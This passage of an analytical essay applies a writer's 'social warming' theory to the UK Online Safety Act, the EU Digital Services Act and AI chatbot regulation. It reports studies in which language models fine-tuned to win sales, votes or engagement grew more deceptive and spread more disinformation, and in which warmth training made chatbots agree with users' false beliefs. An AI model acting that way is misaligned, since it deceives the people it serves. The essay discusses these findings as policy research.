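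Defenders of the Act say the checks help even if teenagers can get around them. Linklaters' *The Online Safety Act 2023* cites Ofcom research in which 3 percent of children aged eight and nine had seen pornography online, and notes that children may reach it by accident through pop-ups or misleading links. A child who arrives by accident is unlikely to have a VPN. This is a good argument for the checks, but the 3 percent figure measures the problem and does not show that the checks have reduced it. To judge the Act by its outcomes, as Arthur would presumably want to, Ofcom would have to repeat the survey over several years.

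Privacy groups object to the checks themselves. The American digital rights group EFF argues that the checks endanger privacy, that face scans discriminate against some users, and that people without identity documents or their own device lose access to parts of the internet. VPNs do not resolve this objection, because people should not need one to read lawful material. Gilbert (2025) reports in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?* that more than half a million people had called for the Act's repeal by September 2025. Gilbert thinks critics have legitimate worries about privacy, free expression and small forums but overstate them.

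The Online Safety Act burdens small forums because it applies to them as well as to large platforms, a choice Arthur might support. Brown (2025), in *Record numbers download VPNs as Online Safety Act forces sites to check*, puts the number of services affected at about 100,000. The Act can reach a small, vicious forum such as Kiwi Farms, which a size cap would not affect. But it also creates paperwork for the volunteer who runs a well-behaved forum, the kind of network Arthur considers nearly harmless.

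In The Guardian, George Billinge, a former policy manager at Ofcom, replied to the critics on free expression by pointing out that technology companies had been taking down speech for years on the basis of "opaque internal business priorities". Facebook trained its software to block violent live streams only after a gunman had broadcast the Christchurch attack, and Meta dropped fact-checking in the United States after Donald Trump's election. Billinge is right that platforms would still moderate speech without the Act. But a national law is harder to escape than one company's rules, which users can avoid by moving to another platform.

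Other critics think the regime is too weak. Jayanetti blames Ofcom's attitude and says users openly incited racist violence on mainstream platforms while extreme abuse stayed up on X. Much of that may already be illegal, so on this view Britain needs firmer enforcement more than new duties.

The government has since chosen a blunter measure. On 15 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, confirmed plans to ban under-16s from social media (Law, 2026, *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea*). The ban is due to begin in spring 2027. It would protect children whatever the ranking algorithms do, but it would not make the platforms calmer. Marshall, in *We can ban under 16s from social media*, argues that children are not the people most at risk of radicalisation. Arthur's theory suggests the same, since the politicians, journalists and voters it describes are nearly all adults.

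### The Digital Services Act

The European law, the DSA, comes closer to Arthur's concerns. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It sets basic rules for online services, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year these companies must assess the risks their systems pose to society, including to elections, public debate and mental wellbeing. They must then reduce those risks, if necessary by changing how they rank posts. They must also pay for an independent audit, share data with approved researchers and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

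A company can grow past 45 million users as long as it accepts these duties, so the exact threshold matters much less than it would under Arthur's size cap. Size is still a crude guide to social warming. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that the platforms above the threshold include Booking.com and the clothes retailer Zalando, which people mostly use to book travel and buy clothes rather than to argue. The risk assessments are meant to deal with this, because a clothes shop and a social network should find different risks.

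The audits fall between the inspection Arthur rejected and the outcome regulation he preferred. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties, and they may test its ranking algorithm to do so. The European Commission can also demand an explanation of how the algorithm works. But the DSA sets no limit on anger or division, so an auditor could approve a careful risk assessment from a platform whose users were growing angrier. The newsletter Digital Politics, whose author sits on a board advising Ofcom, describes both the DSA and the British Act as "almost exclusively transparency efforts".

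The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. On 5 December 2025 it issued its first penalty under the DSA, €120 million against X. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and exposed them to scams, that its archive of adverts was unreliable and not transparent enough, and that it did not give researchers enough access to data.

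American politicians called the fine censorship. In *The EU's Fine Against X Is Not About Speech or 'Censorship'*, Keller (2025) replies that the Commission was enforcing "normal, boring requirements" and was not telling X which posts to allow. Keller is right about the three breaches, because none of them concerned the content of users' posts or how X ranked them.

The breach over researchers' access to data matters most for outcome regulation, because Arthur's suggestion of asking the companies works only if someone else can check their answers. When Narayanan examined Twitter's code in 2023, he noted that the company had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and all but ended the limited research that outsiders could do with its data. A right to data lets researchers check the companies' answers, but enforcing it has been slow. The fine came almost 17 months after the Commission's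 preliminary findings, according to Slaughter and May's *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*, and a platform can change the weights in its ranking formula many times in that period.

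## Whether his approach extends to AI systems

In August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Arthur warned about AI-made content in a newsletter post titled *The approaching tsunami of addictive AI-created content will overwhelm us*. He predicted that software would make a huge and growing share of what people watch, look at and read online, and that people would be "more and more happy about it".

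His prediction depended on connecting two existing kinds of software. Generators such as the image program Midjourney and the language model GPT-3 could produce limitless pictures and text from short instructions. Ranking algorithms could identify what holds each person's attention. Arthur wrote that TikTok's algorithm took perhaps a few hours to do this, and that the average user spent 52 minutes a day on the app. A company that connected a generator to a ranking algorithm could make many versions of a video, identify which ones people kept watching, and make more like those.

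Arthur suggested choosing the best versions with a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one makes pictures and the other, the critic, evaluates them until they improve. The critic normally learns to tell real pictures from fakes, so somebody would have to train it to predict what people like instead. A social network hardly needs a new critic, because its ranking algorithm already predicts what each user likes.

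He also thought the combination might find ways of holding attention that no person had imagined. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and played one move that astonished the experts watching. But AlphaGo could practise against itself because the rules of Go determine who wins, while a video generator needs people to watch its videos before anyone can tell whether they hold attention. That makes learning slower, though a network with a billion users can run many trials a day.

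### Targets that are slightly wrong

In the same post Arthur repeated an argument from his book, that powerful algorithms do damage when people set their targets "slightly wrong". In one of the book's examples, two sellers' programs competed on Amazon over the same book and ignored the price. If one program always charges slightly less than the other, and the other always charges a quarter more than the first, their prices keep rising. In another example, a system for landing aircraft on a carrier stopped the planes but killed the pilots. YouTube set its software to increase the time people spent watching, whatever the quality of the videos, and Arthur says the company discovered that this was radicalising viewers.

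The book also mentions Breakout, a video game on which DeepMind trained one of its first AIs. The goal of the game is a high score, so a program that raises the score does what its makers want. Problems start when a program is built to raise a number that only roughly matches what people care about, such as watching time as a measure of enjoyment.

The YouTube example is weaker than the other two. Anyone can see that a price is absurd or a landing is fatal, and trace it to the instruction that caused it, but a viewer's politics have many causes besides YouTube. Still, the argument explains why Arthur thinks the question to ask companies is what they are trying to achieve. It also applies to any system that people train towards a measurable goal, including a chatbot.

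Arthur was unsure how the flood of AI content would affect social warming. He wrote that it might speed up polarisation, or it might leave each person in a separate world with nothing disturbing in it. Or companies might show people just enough to annoy them whenever their attention flagged. The second outcome would reduce public anger, so it does not follow from his theory that more AI content means more social warming.

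### Slop and the platforms that reward it

Just over two years later, in autumn 2024, Arthur thought the flood of AI-made content had arrived. By then people were calling it "AI slop", meaning material produced in bulk to attract attention. It was spreading on Facebook and TikTok, and Mark Zuckerberg had just announced that Instagram would put AI-made pictures into the feeds of users who agreed to it. Arthur reasoned that the platforms rewarded slop because it kept people engaged, and that they would change the incentives if it did not.

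This is the same explanation he gives for outrage, but the harm is different. Arthur admitted that he found some of the new material enthralling, particularly a set of absurd AI videos of the chef Gordon Ramsay, and enjoying a silly video does not make a person angrier. The clearest externality in his account is the harm to publishers, since small news sites depend on search results and cannot produce as much copy as machines. Readers may eventually lose those sites, although no single reader chose that.

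In a post from about the summer of 2025, "King Canute announces fabulous new policies to stop tide of AI slop", Arthur wrote about the platforms' attempts to limit slop. According to Reletter, the post opens with Elon Musk's promise to clean up Twitter, and a caption describes Google's video generator Veo 3 as already inspiring people on YouTube. The title suggests that he expected such policies to fail, which would follow from his view of the incentives.

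### Chatbots that behave like people online

Arthur's next post about AI, "Retraining Pandora's Chinese Box", was about conversations with chatbots. It opens with the many news stories in which a chatbot "helpfully assists person to go mad". He wrote that some people believe chatbots are revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, while most people see junk. This harm differs from social warming because it can happen to one person alone.

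He connected social media and AI in about late 2025, in "Oh no: chatbots suffer from social warming too". The subtitle suggests that bots might politick just as humans do. Two studies from the preceding months fit that description, and either could have prompted the post.

One is *Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* The researchers took language models and trained them further to win over simulated audiences, a process called fine-tuning. The models competed to sell products, win votes or attract engagement on social media. As they got better at this, they also became less honest:

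| What the models competed for | Gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful. It is a good example of a slightly wrong target, and *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* shows that people are already using language models to compete for attention this way. The 188.6 percent increase means almost three times as much disinformation, but the total could still be small if there was little to begin with. The audiences were also simulated, and real voters might punish lies that a simulated audience rewarded.

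In the other study, researchers built a simple social network and filled it with language models that could post, repost and follow one another. According to the study's abstract, the models formed partisan echo chambers, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarised voices received extra attention. The researchers tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, less weight for viral posts, and hidden follower and repost counts. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Made a Social Media Platform Where Every User Was AI*, none changed partisan accounts' engagement by more than 6 percent, and hiding users' profiles made the partisan divide worse.

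This study supports Arthur's view that harm can arise without anyone intending it. Petter Törnberg, who co-wrote it, blamed the basic structure of the platforms and said the problems arose "not necessarily because the platforms are evil", according to The Week's *What an all-bot social network tells us about social media*. But the study counts against Arthur's milder remedies, since hiding repost counts closely resembles his proposal to remove like counts. It did not test a limit on size.

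Neither study shows that chatbots "suffer" from social warming as people do. Language models learn from human writing, including arguments on social networks. Bots that quarrel like Twitter users may be imitating habits that people picked up on Twitter, so a network of bots is weak evidence about how people would behave if the platforms had been different from the start.

### What his proposals would do about slop

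Arthur is not known to have proposed a way to regulate AI or commented on the EU's AI Act. Any claim about how his ideas on social networks apply to AI is therefore an inference from his general arguments.

The size cap would work less well against AI slop than against outrage posted by people. The best argument for the cap was that a smaller network gives the ranking algorithm fewer posts to choose from. That assumes people write the posts and can only write so many. One person with an AI video generator can publish thousands of videos a day, so a network of 250 million users could offer as much addictive material as one of three billion. Making posts harder to share would also fail to stop much of the slop. As Arthur pointed out in 2022, people on TikTok follow content more than they follow other people, so a video can reach millions without anyone sharing it.

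Arthur's view that a company should answer for the adverts it is paid to show extends better to AI systems. A platform that pays the makers of popular videos a share of its advertising income is in effect buying their work, and it could refuse to buy slop. That would remove one motive for making slop without banning anything. It would not stop people who make slop to win votes or sell their own products.

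Outcome regulation extends to AI systems most easily, because harassment and deception harm people whether or not a human made the post. British law already takes this approach. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI-made content users share on a social network falls under the same rules as anything else they post. But most slop is legal, so those rules do not restrict most of it.

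A milder remedy is to label AI slop. TechnoLlama's *Why AI slop is taking over the world* supports some transparency but doubts that a small label would stop people from enjoying an AI singer they already like. Labels help when somebody passes off a fake as real, but they don't reduce the amount of slop, which was the core of Arthur's prediction.

### Private conversations with a chatbot

Arthur's ideas are harder to apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, which has no feed, audience or strangers. His size cap fails here because its arithmetic depends on users meeting one another, so that doubling their number quadruples the possible interactions. When each person talks only to a chatbot, twice as many people have just twice as many conversations, and nobody can organise a mob in them. If a government split the service into twelve, people would have much the same conversations with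 twelve copies of the same model.

Another reason size could still matter is that AI assistants may influence what their users believe. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* argues that assistants can become gatekeepers that manage the information, ideas and products their users see, and that people who trust an assistant may stop assessing its recommendations critically. If one company's assistant served most of a country, a single decision about its training could affect what millions of people believed. That is a reason to want several companies with different models, which a break-up or stronger competition would achieve more directly than a cap that left one company running all the copies.

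A social network can say that users wrote the posts, but a chatbot company's own product generates every reply. Arthur's argument about revenue also has more force when customers pay. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes companion apps, including Replika and Nomi, that encourage emotional attachment and sell monthly subscriptions with benefits such as longer bot memory. Companies that earn money from this attachment can hardly deny responsibility for it.

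But payment only helps decide who is responsible, and a court would still have to decide what the company did wrong. Platformer notes that the studies it discusses do not show that heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out bots. Arthur's polling about time online and radical opinions had the same weakness. His argument from externalities is also weaker for a companion app than for a social network, because the person most at risk is usually the customer. The argument from revenue does not apply to a model that people download for free and run at home, as they could with Stable Diffusion.

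### Testing chatbots by their results

Outcome regulation suits chatbots well because a regulator can question one thousands of times and count the bad answers. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30 percent less accurate and 40 percent more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Warmth was a slightly wrong training target, and the researchers could measure the damage from the answers alone. A regulator could require companies to run such tests and publish the results, which would be directly relevant to the delusions Arthur wrote about in 2025.

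Short tests would miss some of the harm, because a delusion may develop over months of conversation. Outsiders can see the posts on a public network, but only the user and the company have the full record of a private chat. A regulator would need users' permission or strong legal powers to read it.

Timing is another difficulty. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* reports the view that rules which only clean up harm after it happens will always lag behind the technology, so the law should also cover the design of AI systems. This is a fair criticism of waiting for injuries, but Arthur's preference for judging results does not commit him to waiting, because a regulator can also test outcomes before a company releases a model.

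Researchers can now understand more of how learned systems work than Arthur thought possible in 2022, when he said nobody could open one and follow its workings. The field of interpretability tries to explain what the numbers inside a trained model do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that the company already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, and that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Arthur's claim was too absolute, but his practical advice still holds, because an inspector might use these tools to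 investigate why a model failed a test but would still need the test.

### Chatbots under British and European law

The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. Ofcom says a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, if it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and if it cannot generate pornography. Whether the Act covers a conversation about suicide could therefore depend on whether the chatbot searches the web or answers from its training alone.

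The gap became a political problem when people used Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. Ofcom acknowledged that it did not have enough power to act against the tool. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that the government then promised to make the Act clearly cover chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT.

Parliament passed two laws in April 2026 that let ministers do this by regulation. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Crime and Policing Act lets them extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-made content and to the use of AI for serious offences. The extension could cover any internet service that can produce AI content. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services or features,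 for instance through age limits or curfews. Ministers had until 29 July 2026 to report progress, and must make the regulations within twelve months of the report.

For adults, the new powers cover only illegal content. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusion may do serious damage without breaking any law. Stephenson Harwood makes the same point about material that encourages self-harm. Parliament made the same choice for social networks when it dropped the duty on legal but harmful content. The case for that choice is weaker for chatbots, because a rule about what a company's chatbot tells a customer does not silence another user. Such a rule could still make companies so cautious that their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide with people who need to talk about it.

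The EU's AI Act relies heavily on disclosure. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must label deepfakes. This helps somebody who might mistake a bot for a person, but users of companion apps already know they are talking to software. Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* adds that all providers of general-purpose models have transparency duties, while those with the riskiest models must also prevent harm to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm. That ban would be hard to apply to the process Arthur describes, in which software comes to favour outrage by accident.

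The EU AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses. *The EU AI Act*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the examples of detecting cancer and predicting whether convicted people will offend again, which have little to do with public anger. But the high-risk list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, and those for voting systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could train a model to win real votes, as El and Zou did with simulated ones, without having to meet those duties.
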